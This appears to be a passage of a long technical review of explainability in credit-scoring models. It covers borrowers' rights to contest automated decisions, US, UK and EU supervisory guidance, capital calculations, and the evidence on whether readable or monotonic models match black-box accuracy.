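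A lender must still give people information about significant automated decisions, let them make representations, and enable them to obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and the lender must consider how far the decision relied on profiling when judging this. An officer who always follows the score would therefore probably not count as meaningfully involved.

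UK borrowers still have a right of access to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. But CJEU judgments made after 2020, including SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet, don't bind British courts, though the courts may take them into account. A borrower can therefore ask for an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", but can't be sure that a court would require one.

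### Understanding a refusal and overturning it

The CJEU tied the right to an explanation of a decision to the right to contest it. Several papers published in 2026 argue that the usual explanation tools don't help people contest decisions.

Huang and Grote distinguish contesting a decision from seeking recourse, which means finding out what to change to succeed next time. Someone seeking recourse accepts the refusal, but contesting it requires evidence that it was wrong. Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the data or the computation.

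Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, turn this into a mathematical argument. They call a decision epistemically correct if it follows from the lender's risk threshold and the true probability of repayment for people with the applicant's true data. An applicant should be able to overturn a refusal that is not correct in this sense, because the lender has broken its own standard.

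Suppose a lender refuses an applicant with utilisation of 61%, and a counterfactual shows that it would have approved them at 59%. The applicant may reasonably say that people this similar should be treated alike. If so, the model is wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be the approval at 59%. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a counterfactual supports only the weaker conclusion that there is an error somewhere near the applicant. LIME supports even less. If it shows that asking for a larger loan improves the chance of approval, the model's probabilities are probably off somewhere nearby, but every decision could still be right. Freiesleben and colleagues consider a version of Shapley values even less suitable, because it depends on predictions for people very unlike the applicant.

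These are results about what an explanation can prove by itself. In practice an explanation can still lead someone to better evidence, for example by listing a default on a debt they never had. Freiesleben and colleagues name this kind of mistake as one of three grounds that can justify reversing a decision:

- Incorrect data: the applicant proves that a recorded value is wrong, and the model approves them with the right one.
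- Overlooked evidence: the applicant has relevant information that the model never received and that outweighs what it did receive.
- Conflicting models: other models that the lender could equally well have chosen would have approved the applicant.

To illustrate the last ground, suppose a lender trains 100 equally good models that differ only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 approve. Either the 70 or the 30 must be wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person. This is a good reason for a human to review the file, but a weaker reason to reverse a particular refusal, because the 30% applies to a model picked at random, and the 70 models that refused may all be right.

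Both groups of researchers propose letting applicants enter corrected or hypothetical data into the model a limited number of times and see the result. This would answer the question the Court raised about different data, and applicants rather than lenders would choose the changes. It works best for people who already suspect an error. Applicants would also need to see their own data first, because the credit-card data that Blattner and colleagues used has 652 variables, and therefore more than 212,000 pairs of variables to try.

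Górski takes the criticism further and calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", formal compliance that achieves little. Some of the evidence comes from studies in which lawyers saw the output of tools such as LIME and SHAP and were unsure how to interpret it. These studies suggest that lenders should be wary of showing raw output to customers, but they don't test the plain-language lists that lenders could write from it. Górski would rather have lenders justify a refusal as a judge justifies a ruling, by setting out the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that connects them.

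A justification of this kind would be much easier for an applicant to answer. But a lender could write a persuasive one for a refusal that the model produced for other reasons. The CJEU requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", so a lender would have to check its justification against the model, probably with the same technical tools that Górski criticises. Justifications and technical explanations are therefore better used together.

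### Accredited intermediaries

An applicant who receives a clear explanation still cannot check it. In *Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring*, a policy letter from the Leibniz Institute for Financial Research SAFE in Frankfurt, Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026) see two weaknesses in current practice. Explanations are unstable, since another method or reference group can produce a different explanation of the same refusal. Lenders therefore have discretion to pick the explanation that suits them. For example, a lender could choose settings that make a proxy for ethnicity look unimportant.

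One proposal is for regulators to accredit independent intermediaries to examine lenders' models and produce explanations in a standard format. Each intermediary would write two kinds of report. The consumer's report would give the main contributions to the decision and realistic counterfactuals, and state how uncertain they are. The supervisor's report would cover the whole model, including which variables it relies on, how stable the explanations are and how outcomes differ between groups. Intermediaries would work in secure computing environments so that lenders wouldn't have to publish their models. Lenders would have to use the results when they handle complaints.

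This would relieve courts of some work, because under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment an authority or court must weigh each trade-secret claim individually, which is hard to do for millions of credit applications. Computing SHAP values also requires a reference group of real borrowers, and lenders already face uncertainty about whether data protection law lets them reuse those borrowers' data for this purpose. In their letter, Bauer and colleagues want regulators to settle this.

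A standard format would limit a lender's freedom to choose whichever explanation is convenient, but someone would still have to choose the standard reference group and variable groupings, and the answers given to applicants would still depend on those choices. Intermediaries would also have a conflict of interest if lenders paid them. Bauer and colleagues would bar an intermediary from advising on a model's design and certifying its explanations for the same client, and would closely monitor any that depend on a few large customers. They offer no cost estimate or trial, so it is too early to say whether borrowers would contest more decisions successfully. A pilot could test this by giving some refused applicants the new report and others the usual letter, then counting how many errors each group finds.

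## What bank supervisors ask of complex credit models

Bank supervisors want to know whether a model's probabilities of default (PDs) are about right for the bank's borrowers, whether they will stay about right when conditions change, and whether anyone at the bank would notice if they didn't. Refused applicants want to know why the lender turned them down, but an accurate explanation of every refusal would not answer any of the supervisors' questions.

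Suppose the economy worsens and every borrower's log-odds of default rise by 1. The small credit model still starts from −3, so it now underestimates everyone's risk. For the population in the permutation example, its average PD is 8.2%, but 18.3% of borrowers default. The refused applicant's SHAP values, measured against someone with no risk factors, are still 1.5 for delinquency and 1 each for utilisation and history. They would not change if the lender corrected the starting point to −2, because the correction raises the log-odds of the applicant and the reference equally. The lender can find the error only by comparing its PDs with actual defaults.

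### How a validator uses the tools

Explanation tools still help a validator, mainly by showing what to investigate. A permutation ranking can reveal variables that shouldn't be near the top. If the number of calls from the collections department ranks first, the model has probably learned from data that exist only once a borrower is in trouble. Effect curves and SHAP dependence plots can also reveal implausible effects.

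The validator can then use the tools' output to make a forecast and test it. Suppose the lender wants the small model to replace an additive scorecard with log-odds of −3 + 1.5d + u + h. Their PDs differ only for people with either high utilisation or a short history but not both. For those who also have a recent delinquency, the scorecard gives a PD of 38% and the small model gives 18%. Among 1,000 past borrowers with the usual mix of traits, about 68 would fit that description. The scorecard predicts 26 defaults among them and the small model predicts 12, so the validator can count the actual defaults and see which model is closer.

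This test needs repayment records, and the lender has none if its old scorecard refused all such applicants. The lender can get them through a "second-look" programme, in which it uses machine learning only to review applications that its traditional model declined. FinRegLab describes these programmes as a way for banks to gain confidence in the new models.

After launch, validators can track the average SHAP value of each variable from month to month. A sudden change may mean that different people are applying or that a data feed has broken, and validators can see it long before any defaults occur. But tracking these averages would not detect the downturn described above, in which borrowers with the same files became riskier.

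### A Bank of England study of mortgage defaults

*Machine learning explainability in finance* (Bracke, Datta and colleagues, 2019), an early case study by Bank of England staff and outside researchers, explains a gradient boosting model that predicts defaults on UK mortgages. The team trained the model on loan records that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) collects from lenders and compared it with a logistic regression. Their explanation method, Quantitative Input Influence, computes interventional Shapley values, filling in absent inputs with values from other loans.

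Different people need to know different things about a credit model. Some ask what drove one prediction, and others ask what drives its predictions in general, how it differs from a linear model, or how it would perform in conditions missing from its training data. A single SHAP plot answers only the first of these questions.

The loan-to-value ratio and the current interest rate were among the main drivers of predicted default, in line with earlier economic research. As with the bankruptcy studies, such agreement is weak evidence that a model is sound. Explanations also varied a lot between groups of loans, which is a more useful finding for validators. Bracke and colleagues therefore clustered loans with similar explanations and described each cluster separately.

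They also ran the model on simulated data unlike its training or test sets, which is closer to what supervisors worry about. They concluded that considerable uncertainty about the model remained after this analysis.

### The US guidance of April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their main guidance on models, which dated from 2011. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, prescribes less procedure and leaves more to each bank's judgment.

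The guidance covers complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories, including AI that is neither generative nor agentic. It therefore applies to an XGBoost default model but not to a simple rule that rejects applicants with recent bankruptcies. The agencies expect it to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it can also apply to smaller banks that rely heavily on complicated models.

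To validate a model, a bank checks its conceptual soundness (its design, assumptions and data), compares its outputs with real outcomes, and keeps monitoring it in use. The agencies discuss explanation tools under conceptual soundness, where they write that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for some models than evaluating their theory. This suits tree ensembles, which have no theory of default to evaluate. But the agencies do not require these measures, name any tool or set a standard for accuracy.

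The agencies also expect "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get them fixed. The same principles apply to vendor models, even if the vendor keeps its code secret. The bank can still run its own tests on the model's inputs and outputs, and permutation importance and KernelSHAP need nothing more.

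The guidance is not binding, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for doing so. However, a footnote says supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, including an appendix on compliance.

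The practical effect of this is uncertain. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, points out that the 2011 text was also called guidance, yet the Government Accountability Office concluded that it was in effect a rule. The piece predicts that examiners will keep asking questions, and they seem to be doing so. *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask banks in routine examinations to map their use of AI in lending and other risky areas. Reuters's sources said the subject comes up in every examination.

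Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the OCC listed "lack of explainability" among the challenges of advanced AI, along with validation problems that the industry is still developing methods to address. The three agencies also planned a public request for information on banks' use of AI. Until they publish something more specific, banks have little guidance on how good their explanations must be. FinRegLab found that such uncertainty has slowed adoption, particularly among small and mid-sized banks.

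### The OCC's framework on "super intelligence"

On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued a framework for its examiners on what it calls "super intelligence". Following an executive order, the OCC (2026) uses the term for everything previously called artificial intelligence, plus the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The framework has sixteen components, such as testing, data governance and vendor risk.

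The new framework covers credit decisions, among other uses, but the OCC notes that the April guidance applies to models that are neither generative nor agentic. The new framework is more relevant to systems such as a language model that reads loan applications and recommends a decision. Most of the models discussed so far, including XGBoost, remain under the April guidance.

Explainability is a small part of the framework. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists it as one of nine factors a bank could consider when classifying the risk of a use. Others include reversibility and the consequences of a decision. The OCC also recognises that opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach of the rules, and that a bank's legal duties stay the same. Like the April guidance, the framework creates no enforceable standards.

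The OCC wants controls to depend on potential harm rather than technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. This is sensible, but it doesn't help a bank judge whether an explanation of a complex credit model is good enough.

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework on November 23. As NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports, the group made three main complaints:

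- The OCC does not address the risk that AI will refuse creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and lets banks decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending.
- It omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks.
- It is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk, which affects the limits that banks set.

Existing law partly answers the complaint about refusals, since lenders must still give applicants their principal reasons. But examiners have to check that those reasons are accurate, and the framework gives them little to check against. The complaint about boards is too strong if it means that the OCC left them out, because one component covers governance and accountability. It is more convincing as a criticism of the wording, since the board and senior management "may" set a risk appetite for AI and name accountable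 executives, according to Morrison Foerster's summary. The OCC also tells examiners that banks don't need a separate risk appetite for AI, which helps explain the charge of inconsistency.

A week earlier, Better Markets had called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models. US law already nearly guarantees the explanation. The audits would add more, because an outsider could test whether the explanation is true.

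### UK principles and examples

Two UK authorities supervise lenders' models. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the safety of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how they treat customers.

The PRA's model-risk principles took effect in May 2024 and apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. The five principles cover the identification and classification of models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model performs badly. A named senior manager must take responsibility for the whole framework.

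Explainability matters mainly at the classification stage. A bank sorts its models into tiers by importance and complexity, and it may consider interpretability and transparency when judging the complexity of newer methods. A model that is hard to explain can therefore end up in a higher tier and get stricter validation. The principles allow opaque models but make them more expensive to run, which seems a reasonable way to discourage a bank from using one for a trivial gain in AUC.

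The FCA has written no special rules for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says existing rules apply, including the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime. The first requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers, and the second holds senior managers personally accountable. Firms liked this approach but found it hard to tell how existing rules applied to new uses of AI. A parliamentary committee asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of 2026.

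The FCA responded on October 19 with *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision, contact with firms and testing programmes. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which includes an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the three main areas as the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Explainability is not a separate area. Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations.

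Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that the examples reveal little about what the regulator expects, and that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability. A manager who must answer for a credit model would want to know how well they need to understand it, and a collection of examples can't settle that for every model.

### Models that set a bank's capital

Supervisors are strictest about models that determine how much capital a bank must hold. Under the internal ratings-based approach, a bank with permission can put its own PDs into a formula from the Basel Committee. For home mortgages, the capital required per pound lent is

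K = LGD × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √0.15 × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √0.85) − PD]

where LGD is the share of a loan that the bank loses in a default, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The first term in the square brackets is the default rate in a year so bad that it should come once in a thousand.

Suppose the bank loses 20% of the loan in each default. With a PD of 1%, the bad-year default rate is 11.0% and the bank needs capital of 2.0% of its loans. With a PD of 0.5%, the bad-year rate is 6.7% and the requirement falls to about 1.25%. On £1 billion of mortgages, halving the PD reduces the capital requirement by about £7.5 million, which gives the bank a reason to prefer the lower figure. An error in the level of the PDs, which SHAP values may not reveal at all, affects how much loss the bank can absorb.

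The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes technical standards for banks, published a discussion paper on machine learning in these models in 2021 and a follow-up report in 2023. The EBA did not rule the methods out, but it recommended that banks avoid complexity unless it significantly improves prediction, and that developers, validators and managers each understand the model well enough for their role. It also recommended that banks analyse how each variable affects the output with the others held fixed, check that the relationship makes economic sense, and explain the model in a plain summary. Shapley values were the most common explanation tool that banks reported using.

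Changing one variable at a time can miss interactions. A validator who tested the small credit model this way, starting from a borrower without risk factors, would not see the joint effect of utilisation and history, which is the model's largest.

In the 2025 paper introduced earlier from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as how far someone can explain a model's output to a human. Many supervisors' rules on models require explainability only indirectly, through provisions on documentation, validation and governance. Some supervisors have gone further. FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, made explainability a key point in its December 2024 guidance on AI, according to cdbf.ch's *Explainability of an AI system*.

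Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* summarises several limits that the BIS report identifies in current explanation techniques. Explanations can be inaccurate or unstable, they may not hold for a wider population, and there is no correct explanation to compare them with. All of these limits apply to SHAP.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that requiring full explainability could be impractical for the most complex models. They suggest supervisors could accept less explainability in return for better performance if a bank has adequate safeguards. In capital calculations, they would consider limiting complex models to certain kinds of risk or loan, or applying an output floor.

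An output floor limits the damage from a bad model without requiring anyone to explain it. Under the Basel rules, once fully phased in, a bank's own models can't reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure under the standard method. Suppose a bank holds only the £1 billion of mortgages, each for 60% to 80% of the home's value. The standard method gives them a risk weight of 30%, so the bank needs £24 million of capital at the basic 8% rate, and the floor is 72.5% of that, or £17.4 million. The model with a PD of 0.5% gives a requirement of only £12.5 million, so the bank would have to hold an extra £4.9 million to meet the floor.

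### When the lender chooses the explanation

Most of these arrangements rely on explanations that a bank produces about its own model. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that such explanations can't do what the law wants from them. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. When the law requires an explanation, the party giving it and the party receiving it usually have opposing interests.
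2. A complex model has no single correct post-hoc explanation. Results depend on the method, the reference and other settings, and several choices are defensible.
3. The provider makes those choices and can therefore favour its own interests.
4. The recipient can't show that the chosen explanation is wrong, because there is no correct one to compare it with.

A bank can deliberately produce a misleading post-hoc explanation, but it causes the same problem if it sincerely prefers the most favourable of several reasonable explanations.

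A reassuring explanation is weaker evidence when the bank can choose among several methods after seeing their results. Suppose each method rates a suspicious variable as unimportant 90% of the time when it is unimportant (a harmless model) and 30% of the time when it is important (a harmful model). If the supervisor fixes the method in advance, a reassuring result is three times as likely from a harmless model as from a harmful one. If the bank can instead try five methods whose errors are independent and submit whichever result it likes, it will find a reassuring one almost every time for a harmless model and 83% of the time for a harmful one. The result is then only 1.2 times as likely from the harmless model, so the supervisor learns very little from it.

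Bordt and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful when both sides want the same thing, as when developers debug their own model. Validation at a bank partly fits this description, because a bank loses money if its default model is bad. But the developers may want to launch on time, and lower PDs reduce the capital the bank must hold. The US agencies mention misaligned incentives between the teams that develop and validate models, which is why they ask for reviewers with real independence.

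Unlike applicants, supervisors can demand the model and its data, choose the tests and repeat them. Bordt and colleagues would argue that someone with this much access can examine the model directly and doesn't need the bank's explanation. They are right about specific questions, such as whether approval rates differ between two groups. But nobody can test every combination of 652 variables, and an explanation can suggest which combinations to test first. Used this way, an explanation has some value even if the bank has an interest in the outcome, because the supervisor relies on the test result and not on the bank's word.

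Supervisors could also reduce the bank's freedom by fixing the reference, the variable groups and the method before anyone sees the results. Bauer and colleagues propose accredited intermediaries that would do much the same for consumer credit. The remaining freedom depends on the model. If its effects add up and everyone has agreed on the scale and the reference, there is only one set of Shapley values to report.

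## Credit models that can be read directly

A lender that uses a model people can read has no need for a separate explanation of it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case for such models. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, draws most examples from criminal justice and medicine, but the argument applies to lending too:

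1. A post-hoc explanation cannot match a black box everywhere. If it did, it would be the same function, and nobody would need the black box.
2. The stakes are high, so misleading explanations can do serious harm.
3. On structured data with meaningful variables, such as credit files, readable models are often about as accurate as black boxes.
4. Lenders should therefore use readable models.

### Must an explanation be wrong?

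Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the black box. The claim that this second model can't match the black box everywhere is true of surrogates such as LIME. If a surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a lender doesn't know which 10% of its explanations are wrong.

Once the lender has fixed a reference, SHAP measures a narrow property of the model itself rather than imitating the model, and the measurement can be exact. In the small credit model, "a recent delinquency adds 1.5 to the log-odds" is true but incomplete. A weaker version of Rudin's claim still applies to SHAP, because Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attributions alone can't establish how a model behaves near an applicant. Rudin suggests calling such outputs "summaries of predictions", which describes SHAP values well.

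### High stakes and accuracy

Every cut-off in a default model refuses some applicants who would have repaid. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that in high-stakes decisions even one false positive or false negative could be too many, a standard no default model can meet. The high stakes of mortgage and business lending are a reason to want accuracy as well as readability, so they favour readable models only if those models are nearly as accurate as black-box ones.

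Rudin also argues that models with many inputs are more exposed to data-entry errors, a point that doesn't depend on how accurate the models are. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 inputs. If each has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of cases contain at least one, compared with 18% for a model with 20 inputs. This supports using short models, whether or not people can read them. Lenders mostly get their data electronically, so their error rates will differ, but fewer inputs still mean fewer chances for a mistake.

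### Curves that add up

A scorecard is the oldest readable credit model. It is a special case of an additive model, in which the log-odds of default are a sum of functions, one per variable. Each function is a step function in a scorecard, with one step per band of the variable's values, and a straight line in a plain logistic regression.

An explainable boosting machine learns the shape of each variable's function from the data. For each variable in turn, it fits a small tree to the remaining error using only that variable, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the model. After thousands of rounds, it adds up the trees for each variable, such as utilisation, into a single curve that an analyst can print and check. Such a curve could capture the step at zero profit margin that Crosato and colleagues found in Italian firms and that their logistic regression missed.

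Neural networks can have the same structure. A neural additive model gives each variable its own small network and adds up the outputs, so it doesn't combine utilisation with delinquency before that sum. Another design sorts the variables into a few groups, computes a risk score for each group, and then combines the scores.

Attribution is simple in an additive model because there are no joint effects to divide among the variables. Each variable's SHAP value against a fixed reference is the height of its curve at the applicant's value minus the height at the reference value. This holds only in log-odds, because a variable's effect on the probability of default still depends on the applicant's other traits.

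An additive model also can't represent interactions. Suppose a lender fits an ordinary logistic regression to a very large number of borrowers who follow the small credit model, with the usual 30% having high utilisation, 10% a short history and 20% a recent delinquency. The fitted model is about

s = −3.10 + 1.47d + 0.35u + 0.87h

Its AUC is 0.680, compared with 0.686 for the true model. That looks like a negligible loss, but at the 20% cut-off the two models disagree about 9% of applicants:

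| Applicant | Share of applicants | True PD | Fitted PD | Effect of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High utilisation and short history, no delinquency | 2.4% | 26.9% | 13.2% | Wrongly approved |
| Delinquency and high utilisation, long history | 5.4% | 18.2% | 21.7% | Wrongly refused |
| Delinquency and short history, low utilisation | 1.4% | 18.2% | 31.7% | Wrongly refused |

Explainable boosting machines can add terms for selected pairs of variables, and an analyst can view each term as a heat map. A term for utilisation and history would remove all three errors. The model remains readable with a handful of these terms, but not with hundreds.

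### Curves that never turn back

A monotonic constraint is a lighter restriction. For a variable such as missed payments, the training program rejects any split that would give borrowers with more missed payments a lower predicted risk. It also limits the values of leaves further down so that later splits can't break this rule. If every tree satisfies the constraint, their sum does too. According to Koklev (2025), *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, XGBoost and LightGBM work roughly this way, while CatBoost also adjusts leaf values in each round.

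If the reference has the best value of every constrained variable, the constraint guarantees that none of these variables can appear to lower the applicant's risk relative to the reference. It also guarantees that an applicant who would be approved with two fewer missed payments would be approved with three fewer, if nothing else changed.

However, the constraint does not remove interactions. The small credit model satisfies it for all three variables, since adding a risk factor never lowers the log-odds, yet utilisation and history still interact and SHAP has to split their joint effect. Rudin places such models on a spectrum, as "lightly constrained" rather than fully transparent. Constraining an ensemble of a thousand trees keeps its predictions moving in the expected direction as each constrained variable changes, but the ensemble is still too large for a person to read.

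### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition with Google and several universities, asking entrants to train a black box on data about home-equity credit lines and then explain it. The dataset had about 10,000 applicants and 23 variables. Rudin's team at Duke instead submitted a readable two-layer model of the kind described above, which combines small risk scores for groups of variables.

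Rudin and Joanna Radin reported in a 2019 article that the methods the team tried, from classical statistical models to deep neural networks, differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, which was within sampling error.

This is a success for readable models, but under favourable conditions. FICO had already condensed each credit file into 23 meaningful variables. About half the applicants were bad risks, far more than in a normal portfolio. And with so few applicants, the readable model could actually be a point worse even though the measured difference was within sampling error.

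### Larger gaps on other data

Other comparisons give mixed results. Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, compared logistic regression with XGBoost on US credit-bureau data. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, used personal loans from a European lender. The table also includes the card data that Blattner and colleagues used to test explanation tools.

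| Source | Simpler or constrained model | AUC | Unconstrained model | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blattner and colleagues | Logistic regression, 44 variables | 0.820 | XGBoost, 652 variables | 0.871 |
| Zhao and Cochran | Logistic regression | 0.865 | XGBoost | 0.883 |
| *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* | Logistic regression | 0.734 | Neural network | 0.792 |
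| McBurnett and colleagues | Monotonic neural network, 30 variables | 0.711 | XGBoost, 80 variables | 0.712 |

The three large gaps all involve logistic regression, which fits a straight line for each variable unless the developers transform the variable first. An additive model with learned curves might close part of these gaps, but none of the studies tested one.

For the study by Blattner and colleagues, one company built a model with only 20 variables and a method designed for transparency. Another trained an XGBoost model with monotonic constraints on 187 of its 192 variables. Blattner and colleagues don't disclose which company model got which score, but the lowest score among the six company models was 0.844. These two models therefore beat the logistic regression by at least 0.024 and trailed the unconstrained XGBoost by at most 0.027.

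Zhao and Cochran estimate how their gap of 0.018 would affect lending decisions. If a lender approved everyone with a PD below 3%, XGBoost would raise the approval rate from 65.2% to about 67.7%, and the share of defaulters who got approved would fall by at least 9%. Over a year of US lending at similar cut-offs, the rise in approvals would mean roughly two million more credit cards and 152,000 more mortgages.

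The gains differed between groups. Among people with recent serious marks on their credit file, approvals rose from 8.5% to 13.1%. Among people who had never had such a mark, approvals hardly changed, but the share of defaulters who were approved fell from 48% to 41%. At the higher cut-offs that subprime lenders use, XGBoost approved about as many people as logistic regression or slightly fewer, and mainly screened out defaulters.

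These estimates may be somewhat generous. According to the technical appendix to FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025), the test borrowers took out their loans in the same twelve months as the training borrowers, which tends to produce better results than a test on later loans. The data also exclude anyone whom every lender refused. Zhao and Cochran did not constrain their XGBoost models, so their figures measure the gain from replacing logistic regression, not the loss from adding constraints.

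### The price of monotonicity

Koklev measured how much the constraints reduce model performance. He trained XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost with and without them on five public datasets, using the same data splits and the same search for settings each time. He constrained only variables whose direction of effect was clear from economic reasoning. The losses below are averages over the three programs, as percentages of the unconstrained model's score. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the PD and the outcome, so higher is worse.

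| Dataset | Training cases | Variables constrained | Loss of AUC | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| German consumer loans | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit (US consumers) | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Lending Club (US online loans) | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

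Koklev concludes that constraints barely reduce predictive performance in large portfolios. The Give Me Some Credit data provide the best evidence for this, because he constrained most of their variables. He constrained only three in the Lending Club data, so the constraints had less scope to reduce performance there. If constraints also lowered the AUC of Zhao and Cochran's XGBoost model by 0.2%, the model would lose about 0.002 of AUC, or a tenth of its advantage over logistic regression.

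The results were different for bankruptcy prediction, where the constraints also reduced the area under the precision-recall curve by 14% to 16% on the Polish data. That measure reflects how many of the firms a model flags actually fail, which matters a lot when fewer than 5% of firms fail. The test set had only about 150 failures, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but all three programs showed a loss. One possible cause is the ratios themselves. For example, a firm with losses and negative equity has a positive return on equity, so a rule that higher returns mean lower risk would misjudge it.

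Even a small average loss in performance could fall mainly on certain borrowers. *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* (2025) examines who wins and who loses when XGBoost models of Lending Club loans have monotonic constraints. In IE University's *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, members of the same team report that the constrained model performed slightly worse overall.

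Rudin's claim about accuracy therefore has the broadest support for monotonic ensembles, the hardest of these models to read, which come very close to unconstrained ensembles on large consumer datasets. Short additive models matched black boxes on FICO's prepared data, but plain logistic regression was clearly behind on three other datasets.

Rudin would object to judging models on a fixed dataset. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, but reading the models and then correcting the data improved performance significantly. The same could well happen in lending, but a benchmark with fixed data can't measure that improvement.

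### Equifax and Zest AI

Two companies that sell credit models have published opposing views on whether lenders should constrain such models. McBurnett and colleagues work for Equifax, which offers NeuroDecision, a neural network with monotonic constraints. Zest AI's *Model Explainability* (2025) promotes software that builds complex models and uses methods based on Shapley values to explain credit refusals.

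McBurnett and colleagues trained a NeuroDecision model and an unconstrained neural network on the same 56 variables for 200,000 US consumers to predict default on subprime car loans. For each consumer, they ranked the variables by how many points the consumer lost compared with the best possible value. The two models' resulting reason codes differed in content or order 99.79% of the time.

That figure measures disagreement rather than error. The comparison takes NeuroDecision's list as correct and counts even a change of order as a difference. Any two models with 56 overlapping variables would probably disagree often, as XGBoost and the larger neural network did in the study by Blattner and colleagues.

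McBurnett and colleagues' individual examples are more worrying. In the unconstrained network, a larger past-due amount raised a consumer's score. In the European data, XGBoost gave one customer a better score for having high loan payments relative to income. No lender would want to send out reasons based on such effects. But they don't report how many consumers received a reason based on an effect in the wrong direction, which a lender would need to know.

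They also claim that consumers who act on NeuroDecision's reasons will always improve their scores. This is too strong even for a monotonic model, because one action can change several variables. Paying off and closing a card lowers the customer's debt, but it also removes a credit limit and may raise utilisation on the remaining cards. Rudin counts any proprietary formula as a black box, so NeuroDecision would not qualify as a readable model under that definition.

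Zest AI replies that "interpretable" credit models aren't really readable either. They often have a few dozen variables, many of them ratios, and a large weight means little if the variable hardly differs between applicants. Lenders also use computers to pick the reasons from simple models. These are fair points, and even Altman's Z-score, which has only five ratios, illustrates the one about weights.

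To support its own method, Zest AI took one of its underwriting models and ran the kind of substitution test that FinRegLab suggests, using values from approved borrowers. For each of the eight reasons reported, the average score improved by 15% to 53%, and the reason dropped 5 to 16 places in the ranking.

The test shows that the stated reasons affected the score, but not that they were the principal ones, because Zest AI reports no such test for reasons left off the notice. Replacing almost any group of risk variables with values from approved borrowers should help a refused applicant. The paper also says that choosing a more interpretable model "almost always means giving up significant accuracy", but it doesn't compare its model with one that can be read directly.

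Zest AI adds that accurate models help minority borrowers, and reports that approvals of Black and Hispanic applicants have in many cases risen by 40% with no increase in risk. Zhao and Cochran found a much smaller effect. With a 3% cut-off, XGBoost raised the approval rate of African-American and Hispanic consumers from 56.7% to 60.2%, and with a 7% cut-off it made almost no difference. In the southern European data, a disadvantaged group did worse under the more accurate model. The group's approval rate was 67% of other applicants' under logistic regression but 58% under the neural network. A version of the network trained to reduce this disparity raised the ratio to 84% and still had a higher AUC than the logistic regression (0.765 compared with 0.734).

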